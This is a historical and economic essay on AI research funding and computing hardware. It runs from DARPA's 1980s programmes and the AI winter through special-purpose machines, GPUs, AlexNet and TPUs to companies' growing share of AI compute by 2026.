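Federal funding rose 2.6-fold in four years, or about 2.3-fold after inflation. Over the five years, the American government spent slightly more than $1 billion on AI. The Fifth Generation is usually estimated to have cost a little over 50 billion yen across a decade, or very roughly $300 million to $400 million, depending on the exchange rate. The American response was therefore much larger than the programme that provoked it. Many people doubted at the time that the Fifth Generation would achieve much, according to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the main history of Strategic Computing.

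Some figures for this period are too high. Haigh writes that Lenat's Cyc project got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, an American industrial consortium formed to counter Japan. Liu estimates Cyc's total over 40 years at about $200 million, so the $500 million figure probably covers the whole consortium.

Strategic Computing also changed who got the money. About 60% went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies. DARPA remained the dominant federal funder of AI, but no longer the dominant funder overall. Senator puts commercial investment at around $1 billion in 1985, more than six times that year's federal spending. On that estimate, DARPA's $112 million was about a tenth of the total. The comparison is loose, because companies spent much of their money building products rather than doing research.

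In 1983 a large expert system had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them per second. DARPA's programme aimed for systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 per second. Faster hardware arrived, but expert systems did not grow with it because nobody found a workable way to write and maintain so many rules. *ARPA and SCI* concludes that AI had far too little computing power and also lacked methods that could have used more. If this is right, extra money for computing power or methods alone would have achieved little.

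Some projects succeeded. Carnegie Mellon's robot vehicles were slow and error-prone, but later self-driving cars built on that work. The US military used a planning system called DART to organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA's director at the time said that DART had repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI within months. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and any savings would reflect the high cost of moving an army as much as the value of AI.

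### The bust after 1987

At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, described a worst case in which Strategic Computing would collapse within five years, Japan would give up on the Fifth Generation, the start-ups would fail and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". Much of this happened. DARPA abandoned the land vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to fast numerical computing. Companies found that expert systems needed additional experts to maintain them. Digital Equipment Corporation, whose system for configuring computers was the most famous commercial success, had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989.

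Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s, Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM). He calls this downturn the real AI winter and says it lasted two decades. Universities kept their AI courses and apparently most of their AI professors, but grants became harder to get, which meant fewer places for graduate students and young researchers.

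Federal funding for AI fell later and less evenly than private enthusiasm. The total was still rising in 1988, although DARPA's spending on basic AI research had dropped from $44 million to $36 million in a year. From 1991 to 1996, the DARPA budget that covered its basic AI research and other computer science fell from $35 million to $22 million a year. But in 1995 the agency also spent about $60 million on applied work in intelligent systems and software. The AI winter was not worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea both rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

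### Who paid for neural networks

Research on neural networks, which later came to dominate AI, continued during these years mostly outside the main AI laboratories. The US Navy funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. By the mid-1970s, Rosenblatt had died and the leading AI researchers had turned to symbolic methods, so most people still working on neural networks were in psychology or engineering departments.

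One important group formed around David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton, who had all been at the University of California, San Diego, early in their careers. The Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation supported their work, according to Pyati's *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*. Pyati writes for the Association of American Universities, whose members are partly funded by such grants, and gives no amounts. But the list shows that neural network research did not depend on DARPA's AI managers alone, since a psychologist who modelled human memory could apply to a health agency that took no position on expert systems.

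Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in the late 1980s, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on President Reagan's missile defence programme. His move helped make Canada a centre for neural network research. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small programme, led by Hinton, that included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Jürgen Schmidhuber led another group in Lugano, Switzerland.

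Industry also supported neural network research. AT&T's Bell Laboratories trained networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to sort mail by ZIP code. LeCun worked there, as did Bengio for a time as a young researcher. In 1996 NCR put the system into its cheque-reading machines. Neural networks therefore had a commercial use during the winter, even though most AI researchers still regarded them as marginal.

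Small groups could achieve a lot when somebody lent them resources. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students spent a summer at Microsoft applying neural networks to speech. Within months they matched a system that one of the world's largest companies had worked on for over a decade. Because they worked inside a rich company, their result doesn't show that the method needed few resources.

### Moravec's claim about money

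Moravec blamed falling budgets for much of the long period when AI programs had only 1 MIPS. In 1998 he wrote that computing costs fell rapidly but "the money available fell just as fast". He repeated in *The big freeze* that AI researchers had more and more computers "as funding decreased". Two years later, in *AI's Sudden Boil*, he again described computers becoming cheaper and more numerous, but no longer mentioned a fall in funding.

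The later version fits the record better. In the early 1970s, speech research alone received about four times as much per year as AI had received from Project MAC in the 1960s, or about three times as much after inflation. By 1984 the US government was spending over $100 million a year on AI, so the total can't have been a few million dollars over decades, as Moravec told Hanson. No continuous funding series exists for the 1960s and 1970s, so funding may have dipped at times, but it can't have fallen a thousandfold, as the price of a typical AI computer did.

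A falling price per computer doesn't require a falling budget, because

spending on computers = number of computers × price of each.

If the price of a computer drops from $10 million to $10,000 and total spending stays level, the field can buy a thousand times as many computers. The money spent on five shared machines in the mid-1960s would have bought 5,000 workstations by the late 1980s.

The thousandfold fall also overstates how much hardware spending per researcher fell. Nobody in the 1960s had a $10 million computer to himself, and MIT's AI researchers would have needed about 13 years of their Project MAC money to buy one. In the 1970s, each user's tenth of a PDP-10 was worth $50,000 to $100,000. By the late 1980s a researcher might have a $10,000 workstation, so spending per person had fallen perhaps five- to tenfold.

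The growth of the field could account for most of that. SIGART's membership grew between five- and sixfold from 1969 to 1978 and kept growing well into the 1980s. A constant hardware budget divided among that many more people would have left each with about a fifth as much. SIGART members are a poor proxy for funded researchers, so this shows only that dilution was large enough to matter. The dilution was also partly a choice. Federal funding more than doubled between 1984 and 1988 while typical AI computers were still getting cheaper, so much of the new money must have gone to additional people, projects and contractors instead of faster machines.

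The 1990s are also a problem for the claim about budgets, because DARPA's spending on basic computer science fell while the power available to an AI program rose from about 1 MIPS to several hundred. Conference attendance was falling too, so fewer people may have been sharing the money, which fits Moravec's idea of dilution. A simpler explanation is that researchers with personal computers no longer had to share them. Once most researchers had one, each improvement in chips directly increased the power available to each of them.

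The part of Moravec's explanation that holds up is that AI spread its resources over more people and projects. Whether this slowed the field depends on what a few well-equipped groups would have done with the money.

### A few strong centres or many small ones

ARPA's record in the 1960s is the best argument for a few strong centres. Its grants produced time-sharing, early computer graphics, the beginnings of the Internet and the first large AI laboratories. Splitting $2.3 million a year equally among 50 universities would have given each $46,000, far too little for a computer. The centres also trained people who took AI to other universities. Skinner argues that these results depended on ARPA's bureaucracy and the freedom it gave institutions. But ARPA dominated the field so thoroughly that no comparable group of researchers worked under a different system, and nobody knows what such a group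 would have achieved.

Researchers can share an expensive machine without working in the same place, which weakens the argument that costly equipment requires them to be concentrated. In the 1980s, DARPA paid for MOSIS, a service that combined chip designs from many students and researchers into one production run. A designer could email a design and get a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars. MOSIS handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its peak year.

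The main drawback of having few centres was probably uniformity. Haigh found seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, and all eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford. The leading textbooks of the following years covered only symbolic AI. In one of them, published in 1983, Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences. Students at universities without DARPA money therefore still learned what researchers at a few DARPA-funded laboratories considered important.

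Speech recognition, often given as an example of outsiders succeeding where the centres failed, also shows that those outsiders needed the centres' resources. James and Janet Baker developed a statistical method that ignored most of the linguistic knowledge other groups were building into their programs. They started at Rockefeller University, which had neither speech experts nor a suitable computer, and moved to Carnegie Mellon because it had both. DARPA's speech programme was paying for work there, and Carnegie Mellon tolerated their unorthodox approach, which soon did better than its rivals. When DARPA stopped paying, the Bakers needed another rich sponsor and joined IBM, where their program took about an hour of mainframe time to decode one sentence.

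Spreading money more widely doesn't guarantee a variety of ideas either. When DARPA resumed speech research in 1984, it brought in more companies and universities and required them all to take the same annual tests. Every group quickly adopted whichever methods had scored best. This moved good methods into products sooner, but critics thought it narrowed the range of ideas. Many laboratories that share one test may explore less than three laboratories whose leaders disagree.

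The history therefore supports having several large funders with different tastes, rather than a single funder or very small grants for everybody. Neural network research could draw on psychology, health research, telephone companies and Canadian science funding, so no single agency could end it by losing interest. But this conclusion rests on approaches that turned out well. Small groups surely also used scattered funding to pursue bad ideas for decades, and historians have had little reason to count them.

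Better data could settle much of this. The data would have to include, for each laboratory and year from about 1960 to 2000, the money received from each funder, the number of researchers, the computer time available to each of them, and which of the laboratory's results other people later built on. Even these data would not be enough by themselves, because good laboratories attract more money, so large grants would go with good results even if size did nothing to help.

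The projects that the Defense Department disqualified under the 1969 act offer a way around that problem, because they lost their eligibility for having no clear military use, a criterion largely unrelated to scientific quality. If the department's project lists survive, a historian could compare what happened over the next twenty years to the people and ideas in those groups and in similar groups that kept their money. If too few of the disqualified projects were in AI, the comparison would have to cover computer science as a whole.

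Getting the records may be the hardest part. DARPA commissioned Alex Roland and Philip Shiman to write what became the main history of its 1980s programme, but the contract ended early after long disputes. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that DARPA never openly refused them access to its files but never gave them full access. They got more and better documents from the garages, attics and basements of former employees than from the agency.

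## Special-purpose, general-purpose and repurposed machines

In the 1980s, governments and companies spent part of their AI budgets on computers built only for AI. Ordinary workstations overtook nearly all of these machines within a few years. The next large gain came from graphics chips, whose development gamers had paid for. Special-purpose chips returned in the mid-2010s, when companies such as Google needed enough of them to justify the cost of designing them.

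### Machines built for Lisp, logic and neural networks

Lisp machines were personal computers with hardware designed for McCarthy's programming language Lisp. Researchers at MIT built the first ones in the 1970s, and two spinoffs from their laboratory, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold them from the early 1980s. A Lisp program doesn't usually declare in advance whether a piece of data is a whole number, a list or something else, so the computer has to check while the program runs. An ordinary processor needs extra instructions for these checks. A Lisp machine stored a small tag with each piece of data and checked the tag at the same time as it did the arithmetic.

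The extra speed was expensive. In the mid-1980s, a Lisp machine often cost $50,000 or more and a 1-MIPS Sun workstation cost about $10,000, so the Lisp machine had to run Lisp five times as fast to give the same value for money. Workstations got faster every year, and better compilers removed many of the checks. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987.

Japan's Fifth Generation project built computers for logic programs. Its engineers measured speed in logical inferences per second, each roughly one application of a rule, and aimed for 100 million to a billion. By the time the project ended in 1992, good compilers ran logic programs quickly on ordinary workstations, and few people outside the project wanted the special machines. Interest in logic programming had also faded. A special-purpose machine can lose its value either because other hardware catches up or because people stop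 using the method it was built for.

Neural network chips had the opposite problem, because their method had few users at the time but later became widely used. Hooker mentions two promising but short-lived examples, an analog chip from 1991 and a design called HiPNeT-1 from 1998. A researcher can change a network's design in an afternoon, but changing a chip means paying to have a new one made. Hooker also lists the Ring Array Processor of 1989 among machines that favoured logic programming. This seems to be a mistake, since its designers at Berkeley built it to train neural networks for speech recognition.

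In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard wrote that using dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster". One of them had seen several such projects fail, with analog chips, reprogrammable chips and parallel computers. The hardware was usually expensive, unreliable, badly documented and obsolete within a few years. It also isolated its users, because other researchers could not run their programs without buying the same machine.

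### Moravec and the Connection Machine

In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, Moravec described one of these failures from his own experience. The Connection Machine CM-2 linked thousands of tiny processors in a grid. It was very good at jobs such as simulating how heat spreads through metal, where each point depends mainly on the points next to it, but it was slow at moving data in less regular ways.

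In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, and tried to run his robot-mapping program on a CM-2 model with 4,096 processors. The program combined evidence from a robot's sensors into a map of its surroundings. The sensor data and the map were separate grids, which the program had to align repeatedly in different ways. Moravec tried half a dozen arrangements and never got more than about 40 MIPS, or about 10,000 useful instructions per second from each processor. The Sparc-2 workstation on his desk ran at 20 MIPS, so two of them could have matched the CM-2.

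He also borrowed his colleagues' workstations over the holidays and ran learning programs on a few dozen at a time for weeks. Thirty Sparc-2s together had 600 MIPS, 15 times what he got from the Connection Machine, and his laboratory already owned them. This didn't work for controlling a robot during the working day because the other users complained that their computers slowed down.

Moravec's program suited the CM-2 badly, so his 40 MIPS figure doesn't show the machine's best performance. But he reported that other users had the same experience. Thinking Machines' next computer, the CM-5, connected ordinary Sparc processors through a more flexible network. Moravec thought it would have been more useful, but even the smallest version cost a few million dollars. The company went bankrupt after its DARPA funding ended.

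### How long an advantage lasts

Moravec said that special-purpose vision computers always took about five years to become usable, and that by then general-purpose computers offered the same power more cheaply. A simple formula shows when this happens. Suppose a special-purpose machine will be A times as fast, for the same money, as the general-purpose computers on sale when its designers start work. If the speed of general-purpose computers doubles every D years, they catch up after

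years = D × log₂(A)

For a tenfold advantage and a doubling every 18 months, this gives 1.5 × 3.3, or about five years. If the machine also takes five years to develop, general-purpose computers will have caught up by the time it's ready.

| Advantage at the start | Catch-up time, doubling every 18 months | Useful life after 5 years' development | Catch-up time, doubling every 3 years | Useful life after 5 years' development |
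|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5 years | none | 3 years | none |
| 10× | 5 years | none | 10 years | 5 years |
| 40× | 8 years | 3 years | 16 years | 11 years |
| 100× | 10 years | 5 years | 20 years | 15 years |

The results depend heavily on the doubling time. Moravec's figures for typical AI computers, 1 MIPS in 1990 and 500 MIPS in 1998, imply a doubling about every 11 months. Hooker's figures for microprocessors imply a doubling every three years. Eighteen months is a reasonable value for the period when Lisp machines and the CM-2 failed, but a tenfold advantage would have lasted only three years at the rate Moravec's figures imply for the 1990s.

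The formula also assumes that users get the full advantage in practice, which Moravec did not, and that the special-purpose machine never improves. If its makers keep bringing out better versions, the gap closes more slowly:

years = log₂(A) ÷ (doublings per year of general-purpose chips − doublings per year of special-purpose chips)

Suppose general-purpose chips double in speed every 18 months and special-purpose ones every two years. A tenfold advantage for the special-purpose chips then lasts about 20 years, compared with five if they never improved. If they improve at least as fast as general-purpose chips, the advantage never disappears. So the size of the initial advantage may matter less than whether anyone will pay for the next version.

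Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who took part in the 1998 discussion, accepted that specialised hardware had usually been more trouble than it was worth, but doubted that it always would be. He pointed to Deep Blue and suggested using reprogrammable chips, whose circuits a user can rearrange with software. He guessed that a $20 chip could hold one of Deep Blue's position evaluators, and he put the number of evaluators at 256. The chips would therefore add about $5,000 to the price of a computer, and the owner could later reprogram them for another task.

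Moravec agreed that specialised hardware sometimes had an advantage, and gave the signal processors in modems and graphics hardware as examples. He thought even these advantages might be brief, because Motorola was leaving the modem-chip business now that ordinary processors could do the work in software. Clemmensen replied that hardware designers then find a harder task, such as faster modems. Graphics followed much the same pattern, as video game players kept buying cards that could draw more detailed scenes, so ordinary processors never caught up.

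### Neural networks on graphics cards, 2004 to 2006

A graphics card draws a scene by working out the colour of every pixel. By the early 2000s, programmers could write short programs for this step, called pixel shaders. The card ran the same shader for each pixel. It could process many pixels at once because no pixel's colour depended on another's.

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used this to run a network that found text in images. They wanted to avoid reprogrammable chips, which they considered somewhat expensive and which needed extra design work. They stored the network's weights and inputs as textures, the pictures games wrap around objects, and had the card draw a full-screen rectangle. Each pixel's "colour" was one number in the product of two matrices.

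On an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, the network ran about 20 times as fast as on an ordinary processor and gave almost the same results. Creating the textures, which put the data into a form the card could use, took 88% of that time. The arithmetic alone was nearly 200 times as fast. Oh and Jung used the card only to run a network, not to train it.

Training was harder to fit into this scheme because it needs many long sums, and shaders working on different pixels could not share partial results. Steinkraus and colleagues therefore had to compute each sum in several passes. Their two-layer network for handwritten digits needed about twenty different shaders. They kept the weights on the card and sent it images in groups of 1,000 because the connection to the rest of the computer was slow.

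They trained the network up to 3.3 times as fast on Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra as with their own code on a 3 GHz processor. An ATI card was up to seven times as fast, but it used shorter, less precise numbers. Training makes a huge number of tiny changes to the weights, and the card rounded many of them away, which roughly doubled the error rate.

These speed-ups look smaller against better processor code. A tuned Intel library made the same processor 2.2 times as fast, so the Nvidia card was only about 1.5 times as fast as the processor running tuned code. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, by Chellapilla and colleagues in 2006, reports similar results. Rearranging the calculation into matrix products and using a tuned library made an ordinary processor 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast, while a GPU was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the original code. The GPU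 was only about a third faster than the improved processor code.

By the simple formula, a 1.5-fold advantage lasts less than a year. Steinkraus and colleagues were optimistic anyway, because GPUs were improving faster than ordinary processors. The latest generation had doubled the speed of their program, and new cards could run code written for old ones. A high-end card also cost only $200 to $500, so trying one was a small risk.

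The card also influenced which learning method Steinkraus and colleagues used. They ruled out support vector machines, decision trees and several others because these needed too much access to memory. They chose neural networks, which were less fashionable at the time, so this is a small example of Hooker's hardware lottery.

### CUDA and the large speed-ups

In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs in a language much like C. Researchers no longer had to write their calculations as if they were drawing pictures. CUDA also let groups of threads (small tasks that run side by side) work on a sum together by sharing a fast memory and waiting for one another. Ian Buck, one of the three people behind the 2005 experiment, had moved from Stanford to Nvidia, where he led the work on CUDA.

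Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained networks on a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small cores. Training was 12 to 72 times as fast on the card as on a dual-core processor with a tuned library, and the speedup was greatest for the largest networks. A network with 45 million weights took 29 minutes to process a million examples on the card and more than a day on the processor. With the card, they could train a network with 100 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks. The published networks of this kind that they looked up had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights.

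The 72-fold figure probably overstates the difference between the chips. The GTX 280's peak rate was roughly 20 times that of the two processor cores, so the processor code must have run much further below its chip's peak than the GPU code did. The gain also fell to about tenfold when each part of a network took input from only a small patch of the image, which made the matrices smaller.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used the same card to test whether plain neural networks had failed because of their design or because nobody had trained them for long enough. They trained plain networks with up to 12 million weights by backpropagation, without the more complicated methods that then held the records. They slightly distorted the 60,000 training images before each round so that the network was rarely trained on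 the same image twice. The card trained the networks about 40 times as fast as the processor. Their best network took 114.5 hours to train and would have taken about six months on the processor.

That network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the previous record. Cireşan and colleagues called this significantly better, but chance could easily produce a difference of four digits. The experiment does show that a decades-old method could match much more complicated ones with enough computation. The researchers' conclusion that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms goes too far, because the network also needed the distorted images, and elastic distortions of this kind were an idea from 2003.

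Alex Krizhevsky's early work shows more clearly that fast hardware was not enough. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* (Krizhevsky, 2009) reported that the main step of a convolutional network ran 125 to 150 times as fast on a GPU as on an ordinary processor. He could train the whole network in about 20 minutes, but it sorted small photographs into ten classes with 58% accuracy, compared with 65% for his best result using other methods.

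Three years later, Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won the annual ImageNet image recognition contest with a much larger convolutional network, AlexNet. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The researchers trained AlexNet on two GTX 580 gaming cards, which sold for $500 each.

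AlexNet's training can be checked with the formula for total operations. One pass through the network takes about 1.43 billion operations per image, and training takes about three times as many. The training set had 1.2 million images, and the network went through it 90 times:

3 × 1.43 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The two cards had a combined peak of 3.2 trillion operations per second, and the training took five to six days. They ran at about 30% of their peak, which is close to what large training runs achieve today. A processor 40 times slower than one of these cards, as in the experiment of Cireşan and colleagues, would have needed more than a year.

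Krizhevsky had fast GPU code for convolutions by April 2009, so a lack of code can't explain why AlexNet took another three years. By then he had faster cards with more memory, 20 times as many training images, a deeper network and better training techniques. GPUs made AlexNet affordable for a university group, but its success also depended on the data and the new techniques.

### Google's 16,000 processor cores and twelve graphics cards

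Google tried to reach the same scale with ordinary processors. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network on unlabeled single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. One unit in the network learned to respond to faces, and others to cats and human bodies. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment at Stanford with gaming cards.

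| | Le and colleagues | Coates and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 |
| Processor cores | 16,000 | 24 |
| Graphics cards | none | 12 GeForce GTX 680 |
| Weights in the network | 1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | a couple of days |
| Accuracy of the best face-detecting unit | 81.7% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy of always guessing "no face" | 64.8% | 64.7% |

Hooker says the second experiment used two processor cores and four GPUs. This seems to describe one of the three machines, each of which had two four-core processors and four GPUs.

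Coates and colleagues used twelve graphics cards to do a similar job to Google's cluster, which had more than a thousand processor cores for each card. The cards' speed can't explain this. A server core of the time had a peak of perhaps 20 billion operations per second, which gives Google's cluster about 320 trillion. The twelve cards had about 12 trillion between them, or about 4% of the cluster's peak speed.

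Most of the difference probably came from communication between machines. Google's team spread each copy of the network over 169 machines and ran five copies at once, so the machines had to keep exchanging data. Coates and colleagues calculated that sending a gigabyte of weights over an ordinary network connection takes at least eight seconds, while a GPU needs only milliseconds to process an image. They put four cards in each machine and linked the machines with InfiniBand, a supercomputer connection that can move a gigabyte in about a seventh of a second. They also trained the network a few layers at a time, while Google's team trained all the layers together.

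They changed the network to suit the cards. Their first program reached only 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of over a trillion. They grouped the network's units into blocks, with all the units in a block taking input from the same patch of the image, so that the cards could use ordinary matrix multiplication. This raised the speed to between 700 and 900 billion.

Within about a year, a university group with a few machines could run an experiment that had needed a large company's data centre. Coates and colleagues then used 16 machines to train a network with 11 billion weights. Its best face-detecting unit was right 86.5% of the time, slightly less often than the smaller network's, and it also did worse on cats and bodies. They wrote that they had not yet found a method that made good use of the extra size. AlexNet had achieved far more with two graphics cards and labelled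 images, so at this point the choice of method mattered more than the amount of hardware.

### Who paid for the graphics chips

AI researchers paid for very little of the GPU's development. *Close to the metal* (Rella, 2023) puts the gaming part of the GPU market at $18 billion in 2012 and the workstation part at $7 billion. The gaming figure probably includes more than chips, because Nvidia's total revenue that year was only about $4 billion. But even a much smaller market would have far exceeded what AI laboratories spent on gaming cards.

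Gamers paid the kind of design costs that had ruined the makers of neural network chips, and they funded a new generation of cards every year or two, whether or not anyone used the cards for AI. Nvidia made CUDA work on its ordinary gaming cards, so a student could start with a card that was already in a home computer. ATI launched a rival system, Close to Metal, in 2006, but AMD, ATI's new owner, later dropped it for an open standard, OpenCL. By 2022, according to Rella, Nvidia supplied the accelerators in 92% of the leading supercomputers that used them.

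The large speed-ups came after CUDA, but how much CUDA contributed is unclear because the cards themselves also became much faster between 2005 and 2009. CUDA more clearly made GPU programming accessible to more researchers. Before 2007, a researcher had to know computer graphics as well as neural networks, while Krizhevsky could write his program in something close to ordinary C.

### Cryptocurrency miners and their sites

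Cryptocurrency mining created a second large market for graphics cards. Miners compete to solve numerical puzzles by trying huge numbers of possible answers, which a GPU can do in parallel. Rella argues that games and then mining made GPUs faster and more efficient, and that this helped AI move from symbolic methods to neural networks. The argument holds for games, but mining had little to do with the experiments that led to AlexNet, since Bitcoin started only in 2009 and Ethereum, the main currency mined with GPUs, in 2015. Mining may have helped to pay for later generations of GPUs, though miners also bought up cards that researchers wanted.

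Old cryptocurrency-mining computers have limited use in AI. Mining cards work almost independently, so miners often connected many of them to one cheap computer through very slow links. Training a large neural network requires the cards to exchange data constantly, which is why Coates and colleagues bought fast InfiniBand links. A former mining card can still run a small model or render images.

CoreWeave started in 2017 as an Ethereum mining company and then began renting out its GPUs. By the time Ethereum stopped using mining in 2022, CoreWeave was moving to Nvidia's data-centre chips with fast connections, so its experience of buying and running GPUs carried over more than the original cards did. It is now one of OpenAI's main suppliers of computing power, and Meta has also signed a deal with it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

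Bitcoin miners' hardware is even less useful for AI, because their chips can calculate only one function and can't run a neural network. Their sites are valuable because they already have large connections to the electricity grid, which can take years to get. CoreWeave rents space from Core Scientific, a Bitcoin mining company that has converted some of its sites for AI. The conversion is expensive because AI chips need better cooling, faster networks and a more reliable power supply than mining machines.

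### The return of special-purpose chips

For decades, engineers could make transistors smaller without increasing the heat from each square millimetre of chip, because a smaller transistor also used less power. This relationship, Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Raina and colleagues noted in 2009 that power limits had begun to stop single processors from getting faster, and that most further gains came from putting more cores on a chip. A program gains little from extra cores if it can't divide its work among them. A specialised chip keeps its lead for longer when general-purpose chips improve more slowly, and Hooker names the end of Dennard scaling and of Moore's law among the main reasons for the return to specialised hardware.

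Google put its first TPU into service in 2015. The chip has 65,536 small multipliers in a 256 by 256 square. Each multiplier passes numbers to its neighbours, so the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it many times. Google's engineers reported that it ran their neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the server processors and GPUs they compared it with. They developed it in about 15 months, compared with the five years that Moravec's vision machines took. The first TPU could only run networks, but later versions also train them. Amazon's Trainium uses a similar square of multipliers, with separate units for the other steps of a neural network.

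A 15-fold advantage over ordinary processors would last more than a decade if their performance doubled every three years. The advantage over GPUs was much shorter-lived because Nvidia added tensor cores in 2017. AI companies, rather than gamers, now pay for the development of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

Google and Amazon still have a reason to design their own chips, because they avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. If a design costs $500 million and each chip saves its owner $2,000 compared with buying an equivalent GPU, the company needs 250,000 chips to recover the cost. A university could never use that many, and the makers of Lisp machines could never have sold that many, but Google and Amazon can fill their own data centres with them. They also have outside customers. Anthropic gets most of its computing power from the two companies, and Epoch AI reported that Anthropic planned to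 buy a large number of TPUs for itself in 2026.

Nvidia's GPUs still provide more than half of the world's AI compute. Google's TPUs are second, well ahead of Amazon's Trainium. These shares measure peak speed, so they don't show which chip does the most useful work for the money. Google can accept a lower peak speed if the chip is cheap enough to build and run.

The old rule has therefore stopped holding for chips that multiply matrices. General-purpose processors improve more slowly than they used to, a few buyers are large enough to pay for successive generations of specialized chips, and neural networks have relied on matrix multiplication since before AlexNet. That continuity matters because, according to an estimate Hooker cites, a chip is worth building only if its use lasts more than three years. The specific network designs of 2012 would barely have met that requirement.

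The rule still applies to a company that introduces a new kind of AI chip, but it now has to stay ahead of GPUs instead of ordinary processors. If GPUs double in speed for the same money every two years, a chip that is twice as fast when its designers start work will be about 30% slower than the newest GPU when it arrives three years later. Its buyers would also have to rewrite software that already works on Nvidia's chips. A start-up therefore needs a much larger initial advantage, or a customer who will commit to buying several generations of its chips.

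## Who has held and used AI computing power since 2012

In 2012, two gaming cards performed about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations to train AlexNet. As of mid-2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records was for Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly a billion times as many, or 30 doublings in the almost 13 years between the two models' releases, an average of one about every five months.

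Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, report that xAI's data centre Colossus had 200,000 Nvidia chips in March 2025 and a peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. If Grok 4 had all of Colossus to itself and used 30% of its peak, as AlexNet's training did, the run would have taken about 97 days. The billionfold increase then breaks down into

100,000 times as many chips × 620 times the speed per chip × 18 times as long ≈ 1.1 billion.

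Part of the gain in speed per chip came from a shorter number format. More than half of the doublings came from using more chips, which only well-funded developers could afford.

The growth was less steady than the average suggests. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated from 15 systems that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. But GPT-3, the most demanding model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the most demanding model of 2017, when at that rate it would have needed several hundred times as much. Sevilla and colleagues think the early estimate mixed two trends, with compute doubling every six months for ordinary systems and about every ten months for the very large company models. The ten-month figure comes from fewer than 20 models, so it may be wrong too.

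Since 2020 the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Some of this growth comes from longer training runs, whose length has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. Leading developers may reach that limit around 2027. After that, they will need even more chips at once to keep up the same growth.

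### From national laboratories to companies

Governments still owned the fastest machines with AI chips for several years after companies began to train the largest AI systems.

| Date | Leading AI supercomputer | Chips | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 28,000 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2022 | Frontier, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 38,000 | 40 MW | $600 million |
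| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a, Meta | 25,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus, xAI | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

Pilz and colleagues used company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public records to identify about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. They counted a machine if it used AI chips on a single campus and had at least 1% of the speed of the leading machine of its time. Companies' share of these machines' total speed rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and machines with mixed ownership made up the rest. The leading company systems became 2.7 times as fast each year and the leading public ones 1.9 times, so the ratio between their speeds grew about eightfold over six years.

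The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's machines and none of Apple's. These gaps probably make the companies' share look too small, because governments publish more about their computers than companies do. For example, if the dataset covers 15% of all capacity but half of public capacity, and 20% of the capacity in the dataset is public, then the true public share is about 6%.

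Companies' share of the computing used for AI in 2019 was probably higher than the 40% figure, because Oak Ridge built Summit for many kinds of science and much of its work was not AI. The later shift toward companies was therefore probably smaller than it appears. Public researchers can also rent company machines through the cloud if they can afford it.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI uses chip sales instead of known machines to estimate how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, and who received them. This method covers most of the market. It finds that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total.

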